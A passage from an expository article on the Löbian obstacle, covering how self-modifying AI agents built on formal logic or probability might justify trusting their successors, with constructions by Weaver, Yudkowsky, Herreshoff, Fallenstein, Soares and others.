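Weaver shows that the difficulty appears even when a machine M only builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reasons in the same theory as M and sends an alert when it has proved a statement A that would allow M to act. M cannot act on the alert alone, because it cannot infer A from the fact that A is provable. It has to fetch the whole proof and check it, even though it knows beforehand that the check will succeed. M can have the same trouble with its own proofs. It may have a short proof that A is provable, while the proof of A itself is too long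 for any computer to write out.

The designer can easily fix both cases by letting M act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A. M can then use its assistant's alerts, and the change does no harm if the theory is sound.

But the repair does not carry over to general statements. Weaver's proof of this takes A(n) to be the statement "n is not the code number of a proof in T of 0 = 1". T can prove that A(n) is provable for every n. If n does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms this, and the calculation gives a proof of A(n). If n does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves A(n) along with everything else. So

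T ⊢ ∀n □A(n).

Yet T cannot prove ∀n A(n), because that statement expresses the consistency of T. A consistent theory that includes PA can therefore prove that each case of a general statement is provable but be unable to prove the general statement. Allowing M to act on □(∀n A(n)) doesn't help, because T has not proved □(∀n A(n)).

To approve a successor, the parent has to endorse in advance every judgement the successor will ever make, rather than a single judgement it can inspect. Weaver therefore suggests forbidding the second agent to act. If it only proves theorems, it is an assistant again, and the looser rule is enough. For a self-modifying program, this could mean putting parts of the code off limits to rewriting. The restriction works as long as the first agent stays in charge, but a full rewrite removes that agent, and no agent is left to receive the proofs and act on them.

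A still looser rule fails badly. Suppose the designer calls an action "acceptable" if it leads to the goal or if T proves it acceptable, hoping to cover proofs about proofs at any depth:

Acc(b) ↔ φ(b) ∨ □Acc(b)

The definition makes □Acc(b) → Acc(b) trivially provable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Acc(b) for every b, whether or not φ(b) is true, so the agent will do anything.

### A ladder of theories

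Löb's theorem does not stop one theory from proving the soundness schema of another. This suggests a remedy. Start with a theory T₀ and write □₀ for provability in it. Then let T₁ be T₀ with an extra axiom for each property φ of numbers:

∀n (□₀φ(n) → φ(n))

T₁ adds to T₀ the axioms that if T₀ proves a number has the property, then the number has it. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and each later theory does the same for the one before it. A parent that reasons in T₁ can therefore prove step 2 for a successor that reasons in T₀.

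The successor has to use a weaker theory than its parent. Suppose instead that it used a theory T′ at least as strong as the parent's theory T, and that T could verify this. Then T would prove □φ → □′φ, where □′ is provability in T′. If T also proved □′φ → φ, these would together imply □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), count the rewrites available to an agent that starts at T₇. Its first successor uses T₆, the next T₅, and the seventh T₀. The seventh successor can still act on its own proofs, but it cannot justify an eighth rewrite by the same argument. Every rewrite that relies on this argument lowers the theory's index by one, even if it only replaces a sorting routine.

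Starting higher on the ladder only delays the end of the chain of successors. Let Tω be the theory that combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent reasoning in Tω can approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ for any finite n. But it has to choose a specific n, and each later successor must then use a lower-numbered theory than the one before. Logicians can extend the ladder past Tω with infinite ordinals, numbers that continue the counting order beyond all finite ones, but the chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

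The designer also has to trust every theory in the ladder. Fallenstein and Soares take T₀ to be ZFC, the set theory in which almost all mathematics can be done. They show that every Tₙ is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with the added axiom that a "strongly inaccessible cardinal", a certain very large infinite set, exists. Set theorists commonly make this assumption to prove ZFC consistent, so trusting the ladder requires them to accept little that they don't already.

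*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the outcome as a chain of agents in which each can prove only some of the statements its parent could prove. Goodstein's theorem, that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0, is a good example of a statement that later agents can lose the ability to prove. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 into a 3 and subtracts 1. The second writes the result with powers of 3, changes every 3 into a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. The terms keep growing for an extremely long time, but the sequence reaches 0 after roughly 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ steps.

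Let A(n) be the statement that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0, and let T₀ be PA. PA proves A(n) for each particular n, and it also proves that it can do so, which is ∀n □₀A(n). As with consistency, it cannot derive ∀n A(n) from this, which is Goodstein's theorem. T₁ includes the axiom ∀n (□₀A(n) → A(n)), so it can prove the theorem. An agent at T₁ can therefore approve a subroutine whose halting on every input depends on Goodstein's theorem. Its successor at T₀ cannot prove that the subroutine always halts, and would have to reject it if it needed that proof.

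The loss is less noticeable with ZFC at the bottom of the ladder. ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem, and the statements lost on the way down to it are ones such as the consistency of ZFC, which a delivery agent probably does not need. The limited number of rewrites is a more serious defect for such an agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and later Fallenstein, found unusual theories that allow rewrites to continue indefinitely, though each theory has drawbacks.

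### The suggester and the verifier

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents either reach their goal or do not. Fallenstein and Soares restate the problem for an agent that maximises expected utility and whose design is closer to the Gödel machine. The agent makes an observation o and chooses an action a, and a function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of each choice. As in the Gödel machine, the agent needs only the function's definition, not its values.

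The agent has three parts. A *fallback policy* supplies a default action for every observation, which may be simply to do nothing. The *suggester* is an intelligent component that nobody fully trusts. It proposes an action a, along with a formal proof in T that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a; otherwise it takes the fallback action. The designers need to trust only the verifier and the theory, however clever or opaque the suggester is. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar rule for programming languages in which a running program can modify itself, with each modification carrying a proof.

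If what T proves is true, this agent never does worse than its fallback, because it takes either the fallback action or an action that T proves is at least as good.

Now suppose the action under consideration is a rewrite. It leaves behind a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, fallback policy and theory T′. The parent can approve the rewrite if it proves three things:

- The value of the rewrite is the average, over the successor's possible observations, of the utility of what the successor then does. (Fallenstein and Soares add a term for the chance that the successor stops working as a separate agent at all, for example because something in the environment interferes with its hardware.)
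- If the successor always took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the parent's present fallback action.
- For every observation, the successor's actual choice is at least as good as its own fallback action.

The first two depend on facts about the world, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that the parent can prove them. The third is the designers' own safety argument, which the parent should be able to repeat. The parent can read in the successor's code that the successor either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T′ that its choice is at least as good. To conclude from this proof that the choice is at least as good, the parent needs the soundness schema for T′.

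If the successor's theory T′ is the same as the parent's theory T, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove the schema for these inequalities only if it already proves that every possible action, after every possible observation, is at least as good as the fallback action. That would make the successor's fallback policy the worst of all possible policies. The parent cannot complete the proof without this absurd premise.

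Suppose the van's fallback is yesterday's route, with a utility of 0.6 in any weather, and the successor has a better suggester that could find routes worth up to 0.9. The parent only needs to prove that the successor will not fall below 0.6, but it cannot prove even that by this argument. The same problem arises when the parent leaves its code unchanged, because this model treats that as a rewrite into an identical program, and the agent has no general proof that its own next decision will be good.

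### What this means for the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Gödel machine as a suggester and verifier whose fallback is to remain a suggester and verifier. The suggester is Schmidhuber's proof searcher, and the verifier is check(). Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine faces the Löbian obstacle in two places.

One difficulty is proving the value of switching to a new program. If the new program is also a Gödel machine using the same theory, the old machine cannot prove that theory consistent. For all it can prove, the new machine might derive a contradiction and use it to justify a terrible rewrite. The old machine could accept only successors with weaker theories, so the theory would weaken with each succession.

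A second problem concerns the value of not switching. Schmidhuber's target theorem requires a proof that switching is better than carrying on, and a machine that carries on will keep using its present theory. If that theory is inconsistent, the machine might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. The theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that switching is strictly better than waiting for that rewrite. A machine with "do nothing" as its fallback avoids this problem because it doesn't have to prove anything about which rewrites the old gate would later accept.

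These arguments show that one natural kind of proof fails, but a Gödel machine might still prove a target theorem in another way. In the earlier example of a calculation with a deadline, the reward depended only on what happened before step 10,000, so the searcher could in principle follow both courses of action to that point, instruction by instruction. Such a proof does not require anyone's theory to be sound. The obstacle affects a machine whose future is too long to calculate, because it needs a general reason to expect its successors to decide well.

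### What the discoverers claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the obstacle as a gap in the theory of how an agent could approve its own successors while keeping its goal, not as something that would prevent anyone from building AI. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 announcement of their draft, Yudkowsky wrote that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He also called first-order logic, the kind of logic used in PA and ZFC, a poor way to represent most of the world outside a computer chip. A reply defending the paper in the discussion below the announcement goes further, conceding that by default anyone who builds a safe AI will not have been troubled by Löb's theorem, and that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the problem brings such an AI closer.

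Fallenstein and Soares likewise call it unrealistic for an agent to reason about its physical surroundings by formal logic alone. They still defend the model because logic describes source code well, and they expect self-improving systems to use some form of logic when they need very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. They also suspect that similar problems will arise in systems that do not use proofs, but this is still disputed.

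Yudkowsky defended his approach by comparing the problem to chess. He argued that someone who cannot describe a program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the rules of chess or about what a chess program has to compute, and has no hope of building one that works with limited computing power. He acknowledged that such a description is still a long way from Deep Blue, and that nobody can be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying AI.

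## Logical ways round the obstacle and the procrastination paradox

A remedy for the Löbian obstacle must let an agent approve good successors without letting it approve bad ones. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

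Suppose this agent relies completely on its own future reasoning. It can argue that if it waits now, its next version will either press the button or wait after proving that the button will still get pressed. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent can wait. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent keeps waiting and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

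### The button in formal terms

The argument fits the suggester and verifier design. Pressing the button has a utility of 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does next:

EU(press) = 1

EU(wait) = EU(the agent's next choice)

The fallback action is to press, so the agent waits only if its verifier receives a proof in T that EU(wait) ≥ EU(press). If T contained its own soundness schema, the proof would be easy:

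1. At the next step, the agent will press or wait.
2. If it presses, its choice has a utility of 1.
3. If it waits, its verifier has accepted a proof in T that EU(wait) ≥ 1. By the soundness schema, EU(wait) ≥ 1.
4. In both cases the next choice has a utility of at least 1, so EU(wait) ≥ EU(press).

The two equations don't rule out the mistake. If the agent always waits, the second becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true for any value of EU(wait). The actual utility is 0, because the button is never pressed.

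A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so it proves everything anyway. But the informal argument requires only that the agent rely enough on its successor's reasoning, so it can also apply to consistent theories. Fallenstein and Soares mention two attempts to avoid the obstacle that ran into versions of it, one based on probabilities instead of proofs.

If T is ZFC, step 3 fails, so the verifier never gets its proof by this route and the agent falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The lack of the schema stops an agent from approving a harmless new sorting routine, but it also stops the agent from putting off its task forever.

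A deadline makes the agent's argument correct. Suppose the button counts only if the agent presses it by step 100. At step 100, waiting has a utility of 0, so no sound theory proves that waiting is good enough, and the agent presses. At step 99 it can safely wait, because it will press at step 100, and the same holds for every earlier step. The ladder of theories can handle this case, because an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ and moves down one theory per step reaches T₀ at the deadline.

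Discounting removes the agent's reason to wait. If pressing the button now is worth 1, pressing it at the next step 1/2, and pressing it the step after 1/4, then waiting is worth at most 1/2. An agent that doesn't care when the button gets pressed lacks this safeguard.

### Trust that descends forever

The ladder of theories allows only a limited number of rewrites, and an agent can't avoid this limit by arranging the theories in a circle. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that if T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent, and so on until the last theory proved T₀ consistent, T₀ could combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules that out for consistent theories, but not an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next one consistent.

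Marcello Herreshoff found such a sequence, which appears in his paper with Yudkowsky. Call its theories D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. They use a statement ψ(n), "n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. Dₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x))

where □ₙ₊₁ is provability in Dₙ₊₁. For any particular n, Dₙ can check by calculation that n does not code a contradiction in ZF. It then has the whole soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. An agent using D₀ can approve a successor using D₁, which can approve one using D₂, without end.

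The definition looks circular because it defines each theory in terms of the next and never reaches a last one. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a result by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

To see why these theories are consistent, suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n codes a contradiction in ZF, ψ(n) is false, and the extra axioms of Dₙ have no effect. So Dₙ is just PA, Dₙ₋₁ is PA with the soundness schema for PA, and so on up to D₀. This is an ordinary finite ladder, which ZF can prove consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then D₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if D₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Now suppose D₀ were inconsistent. ZF could prove this by calculation and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would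 make ZF inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, D₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because D₀ proves D₁ consistent and so would itself be inconsistent if D₁ were, and likewise for each later pair.

But each Dₙ also proves that ZF is inconsistent. This follows from Löb's theorem. Let I be the statement "ZF is inconsistent", and let X be "for every n, Dₙ proves I".

1. Suppose PA proves X. Every Dₙ contains PA, so every Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ proves I.
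2. Reason in Dₙ and assume that ZF is consistent. Then ψ(n) holds, so the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁ applies, and I follows. This contradicts the assumption, so Dₙ proves I.
3. Step 2 works for every n, which gives X. PA can carry out this whole argument, so PA ⊢ □X → X, where □ is provability in PA.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ X.

Dₙ can prove of any given number that it does not code a contradiction in ZF, yet it also proves that some number does. If ZF is consistent, the claim that such a number exists is false, though Dₙ never derives a contradiction.

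An agent with these theories fails the button test. Suppose the agent at step n uses Dₙ and presses the button unless a search of limited length finds a proof that it will get pressed later. Dₙ proves that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in Dₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. With the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁, Dₙ then proves that the button will get pressed, so the agent waits. The proof is short enough for a modest search to find at every step, so all the agents wait. The theories' shared false theorem fits this behaviour, because if some number did code a contradiction in ZF, the agent at that step would lose its reason to rely on the next one and could be the one to press.

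### A chain of sound theories

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a chain without this defect. Fallenstein and Paul Christiano worked it out at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. The trick with ψ(n) is the same, now with ZFC, but each theory assumes much less about the next. Call the theories C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Cₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

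ψ(n) → Cₙ₊₁ is consistent

Again Cₙ can check ψ(n) by calculation, so it proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent. The argument that the D theories are consistent also works here. The C theories are also sound, because the only axiom that Cₙ adds to PA is true if Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Proving a theory consistent is enough to trust its proofs that something never happens. Suppose the goal is that the delivery van never enters the river, and that what happens at each time can be calculated. If Cₙ₊₁ proved that an action meets this goal and the van still entered the river at some time, calculating events up to that time would give a proof in PA that the action fails. Cₙ₊₁ would then prove both that the action meets the goal and that it doesn't, which contradicts its consistency. This argument can be carried out in Cₙ in advance, so an agent using Cₙ can approve a successor that uses Cₙ₊₁ and has the same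 goal.

This chain handles the button correctly. "The button will get pressed at some time" is not a statement that something never happens, so Cₙ cannot infer it from a proof in Cₙ₊₁ in this way. The agent therefore has no justification for waiting and presses at once. But a finite calculation can settle "The button will get pressed by step 100", so with that statement the agent may put off pressing, though only until step 100.

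Many goals are neither a single event to avoid nor a task with a deadline. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to an agent that adds up utility over all future steps, provided later steps count for less and the total weight is finite. Let V(a, m) be the weighted utility of action a over the first m steps, and let r(m) be the total weight of all later steps. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the later steps can add at most r(m). Action a is at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for all m and k,

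V(a, m) + r(m) ≥ V(fallback, k)

If a is worse than the fallback, some finite m and k are enough to prove it. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the fallback yields a utility of 1 at the first step, and a yields 0 at each of the first two. Then V(fallback, 1) is 1/2, while V(a, 2) + r(2) is 0 + 1/4. Two steps are therefore enough to refute the claim that a is at least as good, whatever happens later. If the utilities and weights are computable rational numbers, such a claim has the same form as "the van never enters the river", and Cₙ can rely on Cₙ₊₁ for it.

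The agents in this chain lose some theorems, as on the ladder. Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Cₙ₊₁ itself cannot prove. The loss is small by one standard measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal. Fallenstein notes that this ordinal never rises along the chain and cannot fall infinitely often, so it eventually stays the same. The chain also assumes that ZFC is consistent, though a variant needs only the consistency of PA, of PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, and of the further theories built in the same way.

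Logicians had already studied such chains. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with two results about sequences of theories that a program can list. First, there is such a sequence in which every theory is sound and proves the next one consistent. Second, if the theories in such a sequence are all consistent, PA cannot prove the general statement that each one proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh add that producing such sequences generally involves self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, as the axioms about contradictions in ZF illustrate.

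No cleverer axiom could give the full soundness schema and keep the theories sound. This follows from a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh, which *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* cites and *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states in terms of soundness. The theorem concerns Σ₂ statements, which have the form "from some day on, the van is never late again". No program can list an endless sequence of theories in which each theory proves only true Σ₂ statements and proves that the next theory does too. The full soundness schema would include such statements, so the false theorem about ZF results from a general limit. An endless chain that a program can list must either give up part of the schema, as Fallenstein's does, or contain unsound theories.

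### An unknown number of safe steps

Fallenstein's other remedy, *parametric polymorphism*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss, lets every agent use the same theory. Call it P. Its language has an additional symbol κ (kappa), which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave open. P contains PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

κ > 0 → ∀b (□φ(b, κ) → φ(b, κ − 1))

where □ is provability in P. Suppose P proves that an action b keeps the van out of the river for the next κ steps. If κ is above 0, this axiom lets an agent conclude that b does so for κ − 1 steps. Relying on a proof by another agent thus costs one step.

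P is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for:

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false and the extra axioms hold trivially. Everything P proves is therefore true when κ is 0.
- If κ is 1, the extra axioms amount to the claim that whatever P proves about κ is true of 0. The previous case established this. So the axioms hold, and everything P proves is true when κ is 1.
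- If κ is 2, the extra axioms amount to the claim that whatever P proves about κ is true of 1, which is again the previous case.

The argument continues through all the whole numbers. It also shows that P proves no false statement of ordinary arithmetic, since such statements don't mention κ.

Each agent takes an action only if P proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose a parent is considering a rewrite that takes one step to install. If κ is 0, it has nothing to prove. If κ is 1, it only has to prove that the installation is safe. If κ is 2, it must also prove that the successor's first step is safe. The parent knows that the successor will have a proof of safety for κ steps, and when κ is 2, the axiom lets the parent conclude from this that one step is safe, which is all it needs. In general, the installation takes one safe step and the axiom guarantees κ − 1 more, for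 a total of κ, so the parent can approve the rewrite. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, using the same theory.

The designers, reasoning outside P, can draw the stronger conclusion that any action passing the gate is safe for any number of steps, because a theorem of P is true for every value of κ.

The agent itself cannot conclude this, because P doesn't even prove that κ is above 0. If an assistant reports a proof in P of an arithmetical statement, the agent can infer only that, if κ > 0, the statement is true. Goals with no fixed time limit also cause problems. The agent cannot prove that waiting leads to a pressed button "within κ steps", because κ might be 0, so it presses at once. Pressing at once is right in this case, but an agent that first had to charge a battery for three steps could not justify the delay either. The count also works only if each rewrite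 takes at least one step, because two rewrites within the same step would use two units of κ for one unit of time.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

Unlike these constructions, the soundness schema for one theory inside a stronger one has been implemented in software. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented this schema, "if φ is provable, then φ", in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and functions as well as individual objects.

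MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the groundwork. Ramana Kumar and collaborators had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for a statement to be provable in HOL and for a mathematical structure to be a model of HOL, meaning that HOL's axioms are true in it. They had shown that HOL has such a model if set theory does. Fallenstein and Kumar obtained the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

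Their reflection principle works in three stages. First, a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms can't prove it exists, provides a model of HOL. Second, because HOL is sound, any statement provable in it is true in that model. Third, the system has to show that the statement means the same thing inside the model as outside. Most of the new machinery is needed for this step, because the model represents numbers and users' own definitions as sets. For each statement, the software produces a theorem that connects its meaning inside the model to its meaning outside.

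This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the reasoning outside the model assumes a large cardinal, while the HOL proofs it justifies do not. The basic principle therefore provides only one level of such justification. Fallenstein and Kumar also extended it to "model polymorphism", which is related to the method with κ, but this required assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

### Licensed actions and assertible statements

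Weaver changes the rule that connects proofs to actions. A machine M has a *licence* for an action if it may perform that action once it has proved a certain statement A. The earlier example of the assistant showed that M should also accept a proof that A is provable. Even then, M might prove "A is true or A is provable" without proving either part. The action seems justified in either case, but M cannot act because it has neither of the proofs the rule requires.

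If M deletes every mention of provability from a statement before deciding whether it licenses an action, it can turn a theorem into a falsehood. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Without the mentions of provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver instead adds a predicate, written ■A, for "A is *assertible*", meaning that A has a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the step from A to ■A, but not the step from ■A to A. Including that second step would mean assuming that every justification is sound, even those that use the step itself. Some of the axioms let ■ distribute over "and", "or" and "for all". For instance, if every A(n) is assertible, then so is "A(n) for all n". For statements about assertibility, Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which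 does not assume that every statement is either true or false. This prevents a sentence that denies its own assertibility from making a contradiction assertible.

Weaver starts from a theory S that contains PA and adds ■ with these axioms, plus one stating that all the main axioms are assertible. The enlarged theory proves that each of its own theorems is assertible, and that its own consistency is too. This does not violate Löb's theorem, because the theory cannot infer from this that its theorems are true. Weaver's theory keeps all of PA, whereas Dan Willard's self-verifying theories give up part of arithmetic to prove their own consistency outright.

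M now follows the *box rule*, which lets it do anything after proving ■A ("A is assertible") that it could do after proving A. If M proves that A is provable, it can infer ■A and act. If it proves "A is true or A is provable", it can infer ■A in either case. And if it proves that every A(n) is provable, it can infer that every A(n) is assertible, and therefore that "A(n) for all n" is assertible. The step from provability to action is thus part of M's rule for acting, so M doesn't need a theorem to justify it.

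The designers still need S to be sound. Weaver proves that if S is sound, no false statement of arithmetic is provably assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. If S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule would let M act on that.

The box rule alone does not let M hand over decisions to another agent. To allow this, Weaver introduces a sequence of unknown numbers with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₁. Degree 2 means "it is assertible that the goal is assertible", and each higher degree adds another "it is assertible that". The second agent has to prove the same for degree κ₂. The first agent knows that the second will have such a proof, and passing from "provable" to "assertible" adds one degree. Since κ₂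 + 1 is κ₁, the first agent can activate the second, and every later agent can activate the next in the same way.

No ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever in this way. Weaver's axioms are still consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and a large enough value of κ₁ satisfies any finite set of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number", and finds a similar "nonstandard flavor" in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions. He thinks this flavor is probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

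In the button example, the first agent only has to know that the second will act and will have a licence for what it does before activating it. If activating the next agent counts as acting, each agent can use the same argument to pass the task on, and the button stays unpressed. Weaver's scheme, like Herreshoff's, therefore needs a separate guarantee that some agent eventually does the task.

### Whether soundness is a matter for proof at all

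The online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the search for such constructions starts from a mistake. A theory's rules of inference alone can't settle whether its theorems are true, because that depends on what its symbols refer to. For example, a chess program that doesn't know about castling may follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong about the game. On this view, every reasoner has to hold the soundness of its logic as a belief outside the logic, test it against experience and revise it when it fails. An agent with this belief can accept another agent's proof for the same reason it accepts its own, so the obstacle disappears.

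A critic in the discussion below the essay replies that this only moves the problem. Call the logic L, and let L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent with L′ can rely on agents that use L, but not on agents that, like itself, also use the added belief. By Tarski's work, one can even write this belief as axioms of a stronger theory, which leads back to the ladder. The essay's author answers that the second agent needs no belief about soundness, because its job is to produce proofs in L, which the first agent can judge using its own belief.

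This answer works for an assistant that only proves theorems, but Weaver's simplest repair already handles that case. It does not help with a successor that must approve its own successors. If the successor may act only on proofs in L, it cannot use the belief its parent relied on, so it is again the weaker agent in the ladder. If it may use the belief, the parent must trust reasoning in L′, and the essay gives no reason for that trust.

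The critic also asks what the proposed agent would do differently. The author replies that it would reason as before but would not have to prove that its interpretation of the symbols is sound. But an agent that acts only on proofs will reject the same rewrites as before unless its rule for acting uses its belief in soundness. The box rule is one precise way to include that belief, but it was not enough for delegation.

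The essay is right that no proof can establish that a theory's axioms fit the world, as the example of the Gödel machine with wrong execution times in its axioms showed. But the Löbian obstacle remains even when the axioms are true, because it concerns what an agent can derive from them about a successor. A belief that an agent tests and revises is more naturally a matter of degree than a theorem, and later research has moved towards treating beliefs this way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that choose by expected utility and do not have to prove that their actions will succeed.

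## Self-trust by probability instead of proof

An agent that acts on high probability needs to establish less about its successor than an agent that acts on proof. Rather than showing that every route its successor approves will succeed, the delivery van's parent program only needs reason to think that when the successor is 95% confident in a route, the route has about a 95% chance of working. To judge this, it must assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will do and about its own probabilities.

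### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on such a system at a MIRI workshop in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A theory cannot define truth for its own language, but it can describe its own probabilities almost exactly.

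Let P(φ) be the probability the system gives to φ, and let P('φ') be the system's own term for that number. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the online announcement of the result, gives this *reflection principle* for all a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.62, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201, but it may be unsure whether the probability is exactly 0.62.

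The sentence "you assign this sentence a probability less than 30%" shows why the principle does not provide exact knowledge. If G is this sentence, the system proves G ↔ P('G') < 0.3.

- Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that it is below 0.3, which is what G states. Then P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
- Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. The system is certain of that too, so it is certain that G is false. Then P(G) = 0, again a contradiction.

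So P(G) is exactly 0.3. If the system knew this, it would know that G is false and would have to give it a probability of 0. Instead it is certain only that P(G) lies between, say, 0.2999 and 0.30001, and it assigns a 30% chance that P(G) is below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or above. In the discussion below the announcement, a co-author of the paper calls this a modest limitation, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between stored decimal numbers either.

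### Why such a system exists

The goal of the existence proof is to show that an assignment of probabilities can describe itself correctly. An assignment is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem of logic a probability of 1. Let T be a consistent theory that does not mention P.

1. Take any coherent assignment P and list every true statement about it of the form a < P('φ') < b.
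2. Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of T and of everything on this list. There is at least one, because the list describes an actual assignment and T says nothing that could conflict with it.
3. If P belongs to f(P), it is certain of every statement on its own list. That is the reflection principle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem supplies a P of this kind under two further conditions. First, any mixture of two members of f(P) must also be a member. This holds because if two assignments give every statement on the list probability 1, so does any mixture of them. Second, if a sequence of assignments approaches P, and members of their respective sets approach some Q, then Q must belong to f(P). This condition depends on the open intervals. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does the probability of φ under every assignment close enough to P. A list of exact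 values would change completely with the slightest change in P, and the proof would fail.

The argument shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute one. The announcement therefore leaves the Löbian obstacle open until someone develops a computable version and shows a self-modifying agent using it.

### Weakening or dropping introspection

Löb's proof depends on the third provability condition, which says that if T proves φ, it also proves that it proves φ. If "T proves φ" is replaced with "φ has a probability of at least 0.9", copying the proof would require the system to be certain that the probability is at least 0.9 whenever it is. The reflection principle only makes the system certain that the probability is above any given number less than 0.9, such as 0.8999. Löb's proof therefore doesn't carry over, however close that number is to 0.9.

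The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false for this system. The system gives a contradiction a probability of 0 and is certain that this probability is below 0.9. It is therefore certain that if it gives the contradiction a probability of at least 0.9, the contradiction is true, because the "if" part is false. The system can be certain that it does not believe contradictions, whereas a theory that proved the corresponding statement about its own proofs would be inconsistent.

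Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics of knowledge and belief, which don't use numerical probabilities, drop the third condition for both knowledge and belief. In these logics the condition is called positive introspection, the axiom that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. The logics also leave out negative introspection, the axiom that an agent that doesn't believe something believes that it doesn't, because including it would bring positive introspection back.

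Both logics keep the axioms that whatever an agent knows is true, that it believes whatever it knows, and that its beliefs are consistent. They differ in one added axiom. In the first logic, an agent that believes φ must not believe that it doesn't know φ. The second logic's axiom is weaker and requires only that an agent that believes φ not *know* that it doesn't know φ.

Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either logic, but also insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences. These cause problems even without introspection. An example is the sentence δ, defined as "the agent knows that δ is false".

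1. If δ is true, the agent knows that δ is false. What the agent knows is true, so δ is false. Hence δ cannot be true.
2. This is a proof that δ is false, and in both logics the agent knows every theorem. So the agent knows that δ is false.
3. That is exactly what δ states, so δ is true after all.

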